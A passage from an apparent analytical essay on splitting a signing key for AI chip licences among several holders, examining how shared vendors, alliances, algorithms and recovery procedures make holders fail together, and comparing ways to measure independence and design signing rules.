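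If each member had an independent 5% risk of corruption, the probability that at least 11 were corrupted would be about one in 180 billion. The equipment they share is a far greater risk, as the shared interface was at Bybit. Even if an HSM fault that exposed all the keys had only a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, it would be 180 million times as likely.

The high threshold also meant that losing five members' keys could lock the deposits forever. As an emergency measure, Liquid let any two of three recovery keys release a deposit that had stayed in place for a set period. The members' software was supposed to move each deposit before then, which restarted the period.

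In June 2020 a developer, James Prestwich, noticed that the deadline had passed for about 870 bitcoin, then worth around $8 million. For a short time, two recovery keys, which press reports described as Blockstream's, were enough to take the money. Nobody took it, and Blockstream acknowledged the fault. All the members relied on the same software to renew the deadlines, so more members would not have prevented the lapse.

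If each recovery key has a 5% chance of being corrupted and the keys are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are corrupted is 0.00725, or one in 138. If one company controls all three, the chance is closer to one in 20. Anyone who judged the system only by its 11-of-15 rule would have missed this risk. The designers of an AI chip key will also be tempted to add a recovery procedure, because lost shares could leave the chips permanently useless. The key can be no safer than that procedure, so the procedure also needs to be checked for shared suppliers and owners.

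### One public key, one algorithm

Nine holders with nine different HSMs would still share a signature algorithm, because the device that checks a threshold signature uses one public key and one algorithm, such as ECDSA. Anyone who found a practical way to compute that algorithm's private keys from its public keys could sign alone, regardless of the number of holders or the threshold.

That possibility looks less remote than it did a year ago. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The mathematics itself is at fault, so replacing a product would not remove these weaknesses. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to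 resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether they include elliptic-curve methods. ECDSA and the usual form of Schnorr signatures both depend on elliptic curves, so it is equally unclear whether a chip key of the kind described here would be safe. The chips in Petrie's design could not switch to another algorithm with a software update, as a website can, because the method of checking signatures is built into the circuit along with the public key.

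Choosing a post-quantum algorithm would help, but everything would still depend on one piece of mathematics. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack did not affect any system in use.

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block on each chip. Some would check ECDSA signatures, and others would use different public-key algorithms, including post-quantum ones. Each block controls a function the chip needs, so if an attacker broke ECDSA, the other blocks would still stop the chip. If each of two algorithms had an independent 1% chance of failing during the chip's life, the chance of both failing would be one in 10,000. But their failures may not be independent, because the same advance in mathematics,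 or the same AI model, could lead to attacks on both.

Petrie would also include blocks that do not use public-key cryptography. One type shares a secret key with the authoriser and uses AES, a standard encryption method. Another contains 10,000 secret binary digits, and a valid licence must reveal 50 that the block selects at random. Petrie estimates that, after five years of monthly licences, up to half the digits would be public and an attacker would need about a year of guessing to produce one false licence.

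These additions make it harder to forge licences but easier to stop a chip, since the chip needs a licence for every type of block. If the holders lose the key for one algorithm, the chip stops even though the other keys are intact. The blocks without public-key cryptography also rely on secrets that whoever programs them at the factory could copy. Splitting an AES key among holders is possible, but the joint computation is much slower than for a Schnorr signature and might not keep up with billions of licences a day. If the designers gave those secrets to one party instead, that party could not forge a full set of licences alone, but it could stop any chip from being licensed.

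### Different brands with the same parts

The holders should buy different products, and the threshold determines how many suppliers they need. Under a 5-of-9 rule, no more than four holders should use the same product, so the group needs at least three suppliers. Under a 7-of-9 rule, three holders can block, so no more than two should use the same product and the group needs at least five suppliers. A fault that shuts the devices down is enough to block, and so is a manufacturer's refusal to support them. It might be difficult to find five unrelated makers of certified HSMs that all nine holders would accept.

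The count has to cover components as well as brands. Manufacturers often put another company's certified chip in their products because certification can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Common Criteria lets them reuse the chip's evaluation and prove only that they have used the chip correctly. Janovsky and colleagues found that about 62% of certified smart cards cite another certified product as a component, compared with only 12% in the category that includes trusted computing and digital-signature products. Products in that category may contain fewer shared parts, or their documents may just be less informative, so an HSM buyer may not be able to learn from a certificate which chip is inside.

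Three other flaws illustrate how parts travel between brands, and all three exposed ECDSA keys during signing. The sec-certs researchers reviewed each of them:

- **Titan:** Google's Titan security key contained a chip from NXP. The attackers practised on an ordinary smart card that used the same cryptographic software and was easier to study. The attack then worked on the Google product.
- **Minerva:** A smart card sold under the Athena name leaked its key through tiny differences in signing time. The underlying library, from Atmel, had both protected and faster unprotected functions, and the card's developers had probably used the wrong ones. Another 32 certified products cited versions of the library that might have the same weakness.
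- **TPM-Fail:** The discoverers of a similar timing leak in a chip from STMicroelectronics identified one affected certificate. A search of related documents found six with vulnerable versions.

Before relying on different brands for independence, the holders would need each maker's list of components, down to the chip and the library version. Manufacturers usually treat these lists as confidential, but the holders of a chip key would be important enough customers to insist on seeing them. A component list does not show who owns the maker, however, so it would not have revealed who secretly owned Crypto AG.

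### Do separately built systems fail separately?

Even if the holders find products with no common parts, the designers of those products may have made the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this possibility in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on one million further cases.

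The programs were good, averaging about 700 failures per million cases, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when there would have been about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Separate development still reduced failures a great deal. If three of the 27 programs were picked at random and the majority decided, the system would fail on about 37 cases per million, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

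Critics included Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the technique of running several versions of a program side by side. They objected that students working alone on a small problem were a poor test, and that professional teams following stricter rules would share fewer faults. Avižienis's own group later reported very few shared faults among six versions of an aircraft landing program. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had shown only that nobody should assume independence without evidence, not that the technique never works.

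Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a mathematical reason in 1985. Some cases are harder than others, and people working separately tend to get the same ones wrong. If 1% of cases are hard, and every program fails on a random 7% of those and on nothing else, each program fails on 0.07% of all cases, as in the experiment. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.07² of all cases, or 49 per million. Multiplying their overall failure rates would predict about one case in two million, which is 100 times too low. Cryptographic devices have hard parts too, such as generating random numbers and keeping the timing of a calculation constant.

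Evidence from real products is more encouraging. Miguel Garcia and colleagues studied about 15 years of publicly reported vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems, including versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD. They counted the vulnerabilities shared by each of the 55 possible pairs. More than half the pairs shared at most one, after excluding flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit over a network. Closely related systems, such as successive versions of Windows, shared many more. The study covers only reported flaws, and an attacker may know of others. Operating systems also have separate histories and large teams, whereas two HSM makers may have bought the same chip.

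Building several versions of a program by hand is expensive, but AI models may lower the cost. In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) had four language models rewrite parts of three programs that keep groups of computers in agreement. The models worked on one function at a time. A rewrite counted as successful only if it passed the program's tests, differed enough from the original in both source code and machine code, and worked alongside unmodified copies.

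The researchers generated 4,945 rewrites. On one program, 6.5% of the rewrites from three openly available models passed every check, compared with 19.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. Each successful rewrite cost less than ten cents. After two rounds, successful rewrites could replace up to 65% of a program's code. Some rewrites that worked individually made the system stall when combined, so the researchers had to find and remove them. A group of four differently rewritten copies then ran for 24 hours and handled 3.3 billion requests without a fault, at almost the same speed as the original.

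Vogel and colleagues say that different code may still have the same faults, and that they cannot show otherwise. Every version has to pass the same tests, so an error that the tests miss can survive in all of them. One model detected that the original program waited for the wrong number of replies, but left the error in place because its instructions did not allow the fix. But the models repaired three known security flaws without being told about them. One was a missing check that let a corrupted computer impersonate others, similar to the missing checks behind BitForge. For a chip key, the method therefore seems most promising for the threshold-signing software, where the holders would otherwise all run the same code. It would not change the chips in their HSMs or the algorithm behind the public key.

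## Measuring effective independence

Most holders of a real key would have several ties. A ministry might belong to an alliance, buy its HSM from a foreign company and check requests against the same chip register as everyone else. A designer has to consider these ties together to judge how much protection the split key gives. The most reliable way is to list everything that could corrupt several holders and work out which combinations would reach the threshold. Single scores are easier to compare, but some give a dangerous group of holders a better rating than a safer one.

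### Mapping the causes

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the common causes, meaning every party, product or event that could corrupt more than one holder.
2. For each cause, record which holders it could make sign wrongly and which it could make refuse. These can differ. A manufacturer that stops supporting its HSMs can help to block a signature but not to forge one.
3. Find the smallest sets of causes that together reach k holders, which is enough to forge, and n − k + 1 holders, which is enough to block.
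4. Attach probabilities where there is evidence for them.

Nuclear engineers look for safety equipment that could fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes grouping components by similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment as an important step. For an AI chip key, the list of things holders might share would also include alliances, governments, contractors, sources of information and any recovery procedure.

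Suppose that nine holders have a 5-of-9 rule and the following ties.

| Cause | Holders it can corrupt |
|---|---|
| North alliance | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| East alliance | 5, 6, 7 |
| South alliance | 8, 9 |
| HSM vendor A | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 |
| HSM vendor B | 3, 4, 7, 9 |

Forging requires five signatures, and Vendor A supplies five holders, so a flaw in its devices is enough to forge. The smallest set of causes that permits forging therefore has one member. Any two of the other four causes would also be enough. North has four shares, so it could forge with any one holder outside North who takes a bribe. Blocking also requires five holders, so the same sets of causes permit it if each cause can make holders refuse to sign as well as sign.

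If holder 8 moves to a third vendor, vendor A reaches only four holders, and forging requires at least two causes. The change requires one new HSM and no diplomatic negotiation.

It helps only if the causes on the list are separate. If the third vendor's product contains vendor A's chip, a flaw in that chip still reaches five holders. If the government that leads the North alliance secretly owns vendor A, as the CIA owned Crypto AG, that government reaches holders 1 to 6 and can forge alone, wherever holder 8 buys its HSM. The designer should ask who could control each cause and merge causes that have the same owner.

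A computer can search a map of this size completely. Twenty causes have about a million combinations, of which only 1,350 contain three causes or fewer. *The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) presents search methods for payment networks whose members each choose whom to trust. The programs build up a set one member at a time and abandon it once no further addition could make it work. They list the sets that can stop the network separately from those that can make it produce contradictory results, because the two threats can differ greatly in structure and severity.

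Ndolo, Henningsen and Florian (2021) used this approach on MobileCoin, a young payment network, in *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System*. The network had ten validators, the computers that approve transactions, and each needed the agreement of at least seven of the other nine. Any three could therefore stop the network. Seven organisations ran the validators, but one of them ran three and could have stopped the network alone. Seven of the machines were in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government could have stopped it too. Microsoft hosted nine. It could have stopped the network or, by taking over the machines, split it into groups that approved conflicting transactions, though the researchers thought a takeover highly unlikely.

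Much of this concentration arose because validators needed a security feature of certain Intel processors that few hosting companies offered. An AI chip key could have the same problem if its rules required an HSM certificate that only two or three products had. Ndolo and colleagues also calculated the effect of lowering each validator's threshold by one. Stopping the network would then have taken two organisations, but the number of validators needed to split it would have fallen to four.

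### Cores and survivor sets

Junqueira and Marzullo developed a more formal version of such a map. They describe a system by two kinds of group instead of a single number t. A core is a group of computers that are so unlikely to all fail that the designer can ignore the possibility. It is minimal, meaning that removing any member would make the risk too large to ignore. A survivor set is a minimal group that shares at least one member with every core. As long as no core fails completely, all the members of at least one survivor set keep working.

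In the earlier example of two robust machines and four that share a room, each core consists of both robust machines and one of the four. The three survivor sets are each robust machine alone and the four machines in the shared room, which form one set because none of them can fail without the others. A designer who had only t to work with would have to set it to five, since one robust machine and the whole room could fail in the same run. The machines would then need five rounds of messages to reach agreement in the worst case, compared with three if the designer used a core.

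For a split key, a core is a group of holders who can be trusted to include at least one honest member. If the designer of the nine-holder key assumes that only one cause can compromise holders at a time, any two holders with different alliances and different vendors form a core. There are 13 such pairs before holder 8 moves, including holders 1 and 7. A 5-of-9 rule accepts 126 groups of five signers, and 125 of them contain at least one of these pairs. The exception is the group of vendor A's five customers.

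Survivor sets show whether the honest holders can still sign. If vendor A's devices fail, only holders 3, 4, 7 and 9 are left, one fewer than the five needed to sign. After holder 8 moves, at least five holders remain whichever cause of failure occurs.

Finding a smallest core from failure probabilities is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system. Junqueira and Marzullo describe an easier case, in which each computer has one colour. Computers of the same colour tend to fail together, and different colours fail independently. The designer adds computers of new colours until the product of the colours' failure probabilities is low enough. If each computer has several attributes, the problem is NP-hard again. Key holders have several, such as an alliance, a vendor and a location, but nine holders form only 511 possible groups, so searching the groups is easier than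 finding out how the holders are tied to one another.

### Ties that run one way

Saying that some holders may fail together doesn't specify who can corrupt whom. Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring, in *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models*, give the example of a server whose clients download and run its programs. An intruder who captures the server can easily capture the clients, but one who captures a client may get no further, because the server checks what clients send. Similarly, a malicious update from an HSM vendor corrupts its customers, but a thief who robs one customer gains no control over the vendor.

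Warns and colleagues prove that cores, survivor sets and two similar descriptions are equivalent, and that none of them can express clients that always fail whenever their server fails. All four assume that if a group can fail together, any part of it can also fail without the rest.

The direction of a tie affects the risk. In the earlier alliance, where each of five members had a 1% annual chance of harboring a spy who exposed all the shares, the total risk was 4.9%. If only a spy in the leading state could expose them, the total would be 1%, and better security there would protect everyone.

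Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot show which key holder influences the other. Suppose a leader and a follower each have a 1% risk of being corrupted independently, and the follower is also corrupted whenever the leader is. The follower is then certain to be corrupted if the leader is, but the leader has only about a 50% chance of being corrupted if the follower is. The correlation is about 0.7 in both directions. A cause map records the difference by listing "capture of the leader" as affecting both holders and "capture of the follower" as affecting only the follower.

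Alliances usually involve influence more than capture, and an alliance leader may sway its followers more than they sway it. Jury researchers model this with voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader and otherwise decide for themselves. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) translates such influence into ordinary correlations. In the simplest model, everyone is equally likely to be wrong. If each follower copies the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.5 between leader and follower but only 0.25 between two followers. If the leader holds no share, a designer who compares only the holders would find the 0.25 correlation and could miss the government influencing them.

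Warns and colleagues also simplify groups with one-way ties by removing every member that always fails when some other member does. If four of nine holders always follow a fifth, this leaves five. Five describes the group better than nine, but it doesn't measure safety, because under a 5-of-9 rule the holder they follow can still forge alone.

### The Nakamoto coefficient

The Nakamoto coefficient, a popular score among cryptocurrency researchers, measures how many parties it takes to control a network. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in 2017 in *Quantifying Decentralization*, defining it as the smallest number of parties that together have 51% of some resource, such as computing power. They calculated it for six parts of a network, including its software, its developers and the countries where its machines are, and took the lowest result. Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored 1, because most of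 the machines on each network ran the same program.

Many newer networks give validators votes in proportion to their stake, the money they have deposited. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2025) calculates two coefficients for these networks. The first is the number of validators needed to reach a third of the votes, which can stop the network, and the second is the number needed to reach two thirds, which can approve false records. These roughly correspond to blocking and forging.

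If each key holder has one share, the coefficient is the number already set by the threshold rule, k for forging and n − k + 1 for blocking. It adds information once the designer groups the holders. In the vendor A example, forging takes two alliances or one vendor, so the lowest score is 1.

A measure of independence depends heavily on what one counts. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (2026) found in November that the Cosmos Hub network had 180 validators, but that three keys held more than a third of the stake. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026), using figures from October, found that it took four keys to pass a third. Even a count of keys can overstate the number of independent holders, because one owner may have several keys. On another network, for example, the Sei Foundation ran two of the ten largest validators.

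Aliyu, Kannengießer and Sunyaev (2025), in *From Concept to Measurement*, point out that the parties counted could be machines, operators, organisations or owners, and that shared ownership or coordination makes the coefficient too high. *Sybil Defense* (2023), a blog post, argues that the coefficient is useless when the parties are known to coordinate outside the system. That seems too strong, because hidden ties can only lower the true value. A coefficient of 9 is therefore weak reassurance, but a coefficient of 1 or 2 is still a good reason to worry.

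Scoring each kind of tie separately can also miss attacks that combine them. Suppose holders 1 to 4 form an alliance, holders 5 to 8 share a vendor, and the rule is 7-of-9. If holders are grouped only by alliance, forging takes four parties, the alliance and three other holders. Grouping only by vendor gives the same count. But the alliance and the vendor together reach eight holders, so two parties are enough. A search of the cause map finds this pair because it covers all kinds of cause at once.

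Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, prefer Shannon entropy as a general measure of decentralization:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is party i's share of the resource. Entropy rises when there are more parties or when their shares are more equal. This makes it useful for following a network over time, but it does not include a threshold. Ju and colleagues also do not merge parties that one attacker controls. Nine equal validators, as on the Ronin bridge, have an entropy of 3.17. Merging the five for which Sky Mavis could sign brings it down to 1.88, the same as for 3.7 equal parties. Yet one party could take all the money.

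### The effective number of holders

Statisticians often convert correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones. For holders, the formula is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs. To see where it comes from, score each corrupted holder as 1 and each honest holder as 0, and take the average over the group. If a single holder's score has variance v, the average has variance v/n when the holders are independent. When they are correlated, *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the variance as v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent holders whose average would vary by the same amount.

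Nine holders with a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 have an effective number of 9/2.6, or 3.5. Doubling the group to 18 raises it only to 4.1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the effective number of a group with equal correlations cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Kohli used the same formula for the nine AI models that were worth about two independent votes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6 votes. Five of the nine models already provided 90% of the whole panel's effective number.

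The formula suits questions about averages, such as how far a survey is likely to be from the truth. The effective number is a poor measure of the risk of forging, which is a rare joint failure. In the beta-binomial model with the same correlation, forging became about 450 times as likely, while the effective number of holders fell by only about 60%, from nine to 3.5.

Two groups with the same effective number can also have very different risks. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a model in which all members copy one common choice with some probability, and otherwise decide independently. Suppose nine holders each have a 5% risk, and all nine have the same outcome in a fifth of all years. The correlation is again 0.2 and the effective number is again 3.5. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the probability of forging is 0.010, close to the beta-binomial model's 0.015. Under a 9-of-9 rule it is still 0.010,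 while in the beta-binomial model it falls to 0.00017. A designer who chose the wrong model would make a 60-fold error and could not detect it from the effective number. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports the same problem in voting research, where groups with equal pairwise correlations can have very different majority results.

Correlation also matters more as the joint failure gets rarer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. An adviser errs when its random score passes a cut-off, and the scores share a common component. Independent advisers would all be wrong on one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the scores, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on one in 66.

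Kohli also used another version of the effective number, which divides n by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. For holders in complete blocs, that eigenvalue is the size of the largest bloc. The version above gives 2.8 both for blocs of four, three and two and for a bloc of five with four independent holders. The eigenvalue version gives 2.25 and 1.8, which ranks them correctly for a 5-of-9 rule. But it gives 3 for three blocs of three and 2.25 for blocs of four, three and two, although both have the same probability of forging under that rule.

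### Beta factors and shocks

Backup pumps and generators in a nuclear plant are of little use if one cause disables them all. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the first guideline on modelling such failures appeared in a 1975 reactor safety study. The simplest model has one parameter, the beta factor, which is the fraction of each component's risk of failure that comes from causes common to all the components.

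Suppose each of the nine holders has a 5% risk of being corrupted, and one tenth of that risk comes from a cause common to all of them. The probability of forging is then at least 0.5%, about 150 times the figure for independent holders. Raising the threshold cannot bring it below 0.5%, because the common cause corrupts every holder. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual for reliability software, states the assumption that all the components fail if the common cause occurs.

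| Nine holders, 5% risk each | Effective number | 5-of-9: forging | 9-of-9: forging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 0.000033 | 0.000000000002 |
| Beta factor of one tenth | 5.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.015 | 0.00017 |
| One shared fate in a fifth of years | 3.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Blocs of 4, 3 and 2 | 2.8 | 0.00725 | 0.000125 |
| Bloc of 5 and four independent | 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |

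The beta-factor group has a higher effective number than the beta-binomial group, but under a 9-of-9 rule it is about 30 times as likely to forge.

A beta factor is a reasonable model of a broken signature algorithm, which defeats every holder, but a poor model of vendor A, which reaches five of the nine holders. It would also exaggerate the danger from a two-member alliance. Rausand and Lundteigen cover models that allow partial failures. In the binomial failure rate model, a shock such as a flood or a bad update occasionally occurs, and each component then fails with a certain probability. The multiple beta-factor model assigns separate weights to failures of two components, three components and so on.

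For a key with a cause map, it is more natural to give each cause its own shock, with its own probability and list of holders. In the nine-holder example, let each alliance have a 5% annual chance of acting against the rules and each vendor a 1% chance, and assume that the causes are independent. Ignore the risk that a holder is corrupted alone. Before holder 8 moves, forging requires either vendor A or at least two of the other four causes:

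0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0086 = 0.0185,

or one in 54. With holder 8 at a third vendor, which also has a 1% risk, the probability falls to 0.0106, or one in 94. So the smallest set of causes doubles in size, but the risk falls by only 43%. Most of what remains comes from two alliances acting together, which has a probability of 0.00725 and does not depend on where anyone buys an HSM.

The model can also allow for causes that affect only some of their targets. If vendor A's customers run different firmware versions, a flaw might have an 80% chance of affecting each of them independently. The chance of it affecting all five would then be about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the chance of vendor A alone causing a forgery would fall from 1% to 0.33%.

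*Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) uses a related model that allows any pattern of joint failure within an organisation but assumes that organisations fail independently of each other. The probability for the whole system is then the product of one term per organisation. This is convenient, but it requires every member to belong to exactly one group. Holder 1 belongs to the North alliance and is also a customer of vendor A, so the product would be wrong. Modelling the shocks separately allows them to affect overlapping groups of holders.

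Their main weakness is the assumption that the causes are independent. A war could make an alliance more likely to abuse its shares and also give an intelligence agency a reason to use a flaw it had kept in reserve. Designers can add war as another cause that affects many holders, but only if they anticipate it.

### Where the probabilities would come from

The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and good evidence would be hard to get. Nuclear analysts can pool years of records from many similar pumps and valves. Even so, common-cause rates differ so much between types of equipment that researchers now estimate them separately, and the NRC warns that uncertainties in the method can lead to overestimates. Nobody has comparable records for states that jointly hold keys, and applying a beta factor estimated for pumps to them would be unjustified.

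A clean record is weaker evidence about shared risks than about individual ones. Suppose nine holders have run a key for ten years without trouble. If they were independent, this would be 90 years of evidence, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that each holder's annual risk was below 3.3%. For a cause that would affect all nine at once, it is only ten years of evidence, and the same confidence level only shows that the annual risk is below 26%. Showing that this shared risk was below 1% would take about 300 years without trouble.

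An unknown probability widens the range of estimated risk, but a secret tie missing from the model can make the whole range too low. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, but before 2020 a careful map of its customers' dependencies would have listed it as a neutral supplier, probably with a low probability of compromise. Designers can at least test how much depends on what they don't know by treating each pair of causes in turn as linked and checking whether that one link would permit forging.

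Much of the map would have to rest on expert judgement. "Unlikely" may mean 1% to one expert and 20% to another, so designers should ask each expert for numerical ranges before the group discusses them. Experts who read the same intelligence reports are not independent either. If rival states shared a key, each would have a motive to look for the others' hidden ties. Each could draw its own map, and the designers could combine them. States would leave out their own ties and perhaps invent some for their rivals, but the combined map would probably still be larger and better than one from a neutral panel.

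Candidates would also learn to look independent. If the designers measured independence by UN votes, a state that wanted a share could oppose its ally on a few resolutions that neither cared about. A vendor could sell the same device under two names. Harding, in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, raised this problem in reply to Srinivasan and Lee. Many of their figures came from names, software versions and trading volumes that people report about themselves and sometimes fake, so an analyst has to adjust them subjectively. Srinivasan and Lee hoped that designers would optimise for their score, which would give people more reason to fake the inputs. Evidence that is hard to fake is more useful, such as a laboratory's examination of the chips inside an HSM, or a past refusal that harmed the state's own interests.

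### What to report

Designers should publish the smallest sets of causes and a range of probabilities beside any single score. For the nine-holder key, the central figures use the risks of 5% and 1% from above. The ranges let the risk vary from 1% to 10% for each alliance and from 0.1% to 5% for each vendor.

| | Holder 8 with vendor A | Holder 8 with a third vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest causes that permit forging | 1 (vendor A) | 2 (for example, East and South) |
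| Fewest causes that permit blocking | 1 | 2 |
| Effective number of holders | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Annual probability of forging, central figure | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Annual probability of forging, range | 0.1% to 9% | 0.04% to 6% |

Moving holder 8 to a third vendor makes forging less likely for any given pair of risks within the estimated limits. The effective number shows almost none of this benefit. The probability ranges for the two arrangements overlap heavily, but the uncertainty is mostly the same for both. The designers can therefore be confident that the move is worth making, even though they cannot say whether the annual risk afterwards is nearer to one in 2,000 or one in 20.

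## Signing rules that take blocs into account

A designer can end a dependence on one vendor by buying a different HSM. The designer cannot dissolve an alliance between key holders, but can choose which groups of holders may sign. A k-of-n rule only counts signatures, while a more detailed rule can accept some groups and reject others of the same size. For example, it could accept six signatures from three alliances but reject six from two.

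### Listing the groups that may sign

An access structure is the full list of groups of holders allowed to use the key. Adding a holder to an allowed group never makes it disallowed, so it is enough to list the smallest allowed groups. For a 5-of-9 rule, these are the 126 groups of five. The groups that are not allowed to use the key form the adversary structure. They cannot forge a signature even if all their members are corrupted. Under this rule, the largest of them are the 126 groups of four.

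Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki showed in 1987 that a dealer can split a secret according to any such list. In their scheme, as Alpos describes it, the dealer shares the secret separately for every allowed group. This is secure, but holders must keep many shares. Under a 5-of-9 rule, each holder belongs to 70 of the 126 groups of five and has to keep 70 shares, whereas Shamir's scheme needs only one.

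A year later Josh Benaloh and Jerry Leichter replaced the list with a formula, such as "two of these three holders and two of those three". The dealer works through the formula from the outside in. At an "and", the dealer splits the secret into random parts that add up to it. At an "or", the dealer gives each branch the whole secret. At a threshold, the dealer uses Shamir's scheme. The number of shares depends on the length of the formula, which can be far shorter than the list. cryptobern describes an organisation with 16 members and four areas. Approval requires three areas, and each of those needs its head and two of its four other members to approve. Some of these other members serve two areas. The rule fits in one sentence, but 792 minimal groups satisfy it.

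In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer studied joint computations in general, starting with the groups that might be corrupted. One of their conditions also applies to keys. Suppose a designer lists the groups of holders that might turn against the rules, and wants a signing rule that lets none of them forge or block a signature. Such a rule exists exactly when no two groups on the list together include all the holders. If two groups did, and the first refused to sign, everyone left would belong to the second. Either those holders could sign, in which case the second group could forge, or they could not, in which case the first group could block.

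A group can block a signature if the holders outside it are too few to sign. Under a 5-of-9 rule, groups of up to four cannot forge a signature, and any two of them include at most eight of the nine holders, so every group that is too small to forge is also too small to block. Under a 7-of-9 rule, groups of up to six cannot forge, but two groups of six can include all nine holders, so some groups that cannot forge can still block.

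### Sixteen servers in four locations

In 2001 Christian Cachin, a cryptographer then at IBM, gave an example of how a more detailed rule can help. Sixteen servers are spread across four locations and four operating systems, with one server for each combination. A power cut could stop every server at one location, and a software flaw could affect every server running the same operating system.

Alpos gives a rule that survives the failure of one location and one system at the same time. A decision needs at least three servers in each of three locations and at least three running each of three systems. One location and one system together account for seven servers (4 + 4 − 1). The remaining nine run three systems at each of three locations, which is just enough to meet the rule.

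These servers run a consensus protocol to agree on one order of events. Such protocols typically need more than three times as many servers as there are faulty ones, though the bound depends on timing and the kind of fault (Cachin 2019, *Consensus with Asymmetric Trust*). A threshold protocol with 16 servers can therefore tolerate only five faulty ones. Rules that are not thresholds require that no three of the groups that may fail include all the servers between them. Cachin's example meets this requirement because three locations and three systems cover only 15 of the 16 servers.

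However, the other rule tolerates more faults than the threshold protocol only when they follow the pattern its designer expected. The threshold protocol tolerates any five faulty servers, while the other rule is guaranteed to tolerate only any three. Four can defeat it if they are, say, the Linux and Windows servers in both Paris and Tokyo. Those two cities would have only two working servers each, so only two locations would have the three working servers that the rule requires.

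The limit of five comes from consensus and does not apply to signing alone. An ordinary 8-of-16 signing rule tolerates any seven corrupted holders, wherever they are, because it takes eight to forge a signature and nine to block one. Holders of an AI chip key would face the stricter limit only if they also had to agree on a common record, such as how many licences each country had used. *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services* (Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz, 2002) describes a certification service that both signs and keeps records. The service needs more than 3t servers to keep its records consistent when t are corrupted, but only t + 1 of them to produce a signature.

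### Two organisations

Alpos takes another example from recent research, in which holders 1 to 5 belong to one organisation and holders 6 to 9 to another. The attacker is probably inside one of the organisations and can corrupt its own colleagues most easily. Any five holders may sign together, or any four if two come from each organisation.

Compared with a 5-of-9 rule, this rule gives honest holders 60 more ways to sign, each using a group of four. Only 66 of the 126 groups of five can still block a signature, but any of those 60 groups of four can also forge a signature.

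Giving some holders more votes than others could not produce this rule. Holders 1, 2, 6 and 7 can sign together, and so can holders 3, 4, 8 and 9, so these eight would need at least twice the required number of votes between them. But holders 1 to 4 cannot sign without another holder, and neither can holders 6 to 9, so the same eight would have less than twice the required number.

The rule assumes that the attacker corrupts at most four holders. If the larger organisation acts as a bloc, its five members satisfy the "any five" condition and can forge alone. They can also block alone, because the other four holders are all from one organisation and cannot sign without them.

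Requiring two holders from each organisation stops the larger one from forging alone, but it makes blocking easier. Three of the four holders in the smaller organisation can now block, and so can four of the five in the larger one. The table compares the rules, first with an independent 5% risk of corruption for each holder, then with a 5% risk that each organisation acts as a bloc.

| Rule | Separate holders: forging | Separate holders: blocking | Whole organisations: forging | Whole organisations: blocking |
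|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 0.000033 | 0.000033 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Any five, or two from each | 0.00032 | 0.000018 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Always two from each | 0.00032 | 0.00051 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |

The rule in Alpos's thesis halves the risk that separate holders block a signature but increases the risk that they forge one tenfold. It does not protect against capture of the larger organisation. Requiring two holders from each organisation to sign makes forgery by whole organisations 20 times less likely but almost doubles the risk of blocking.

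Every signing rule involves this trade-off. The two organisations together include all the holders, so if neither can sign without the other, each can block a signature.

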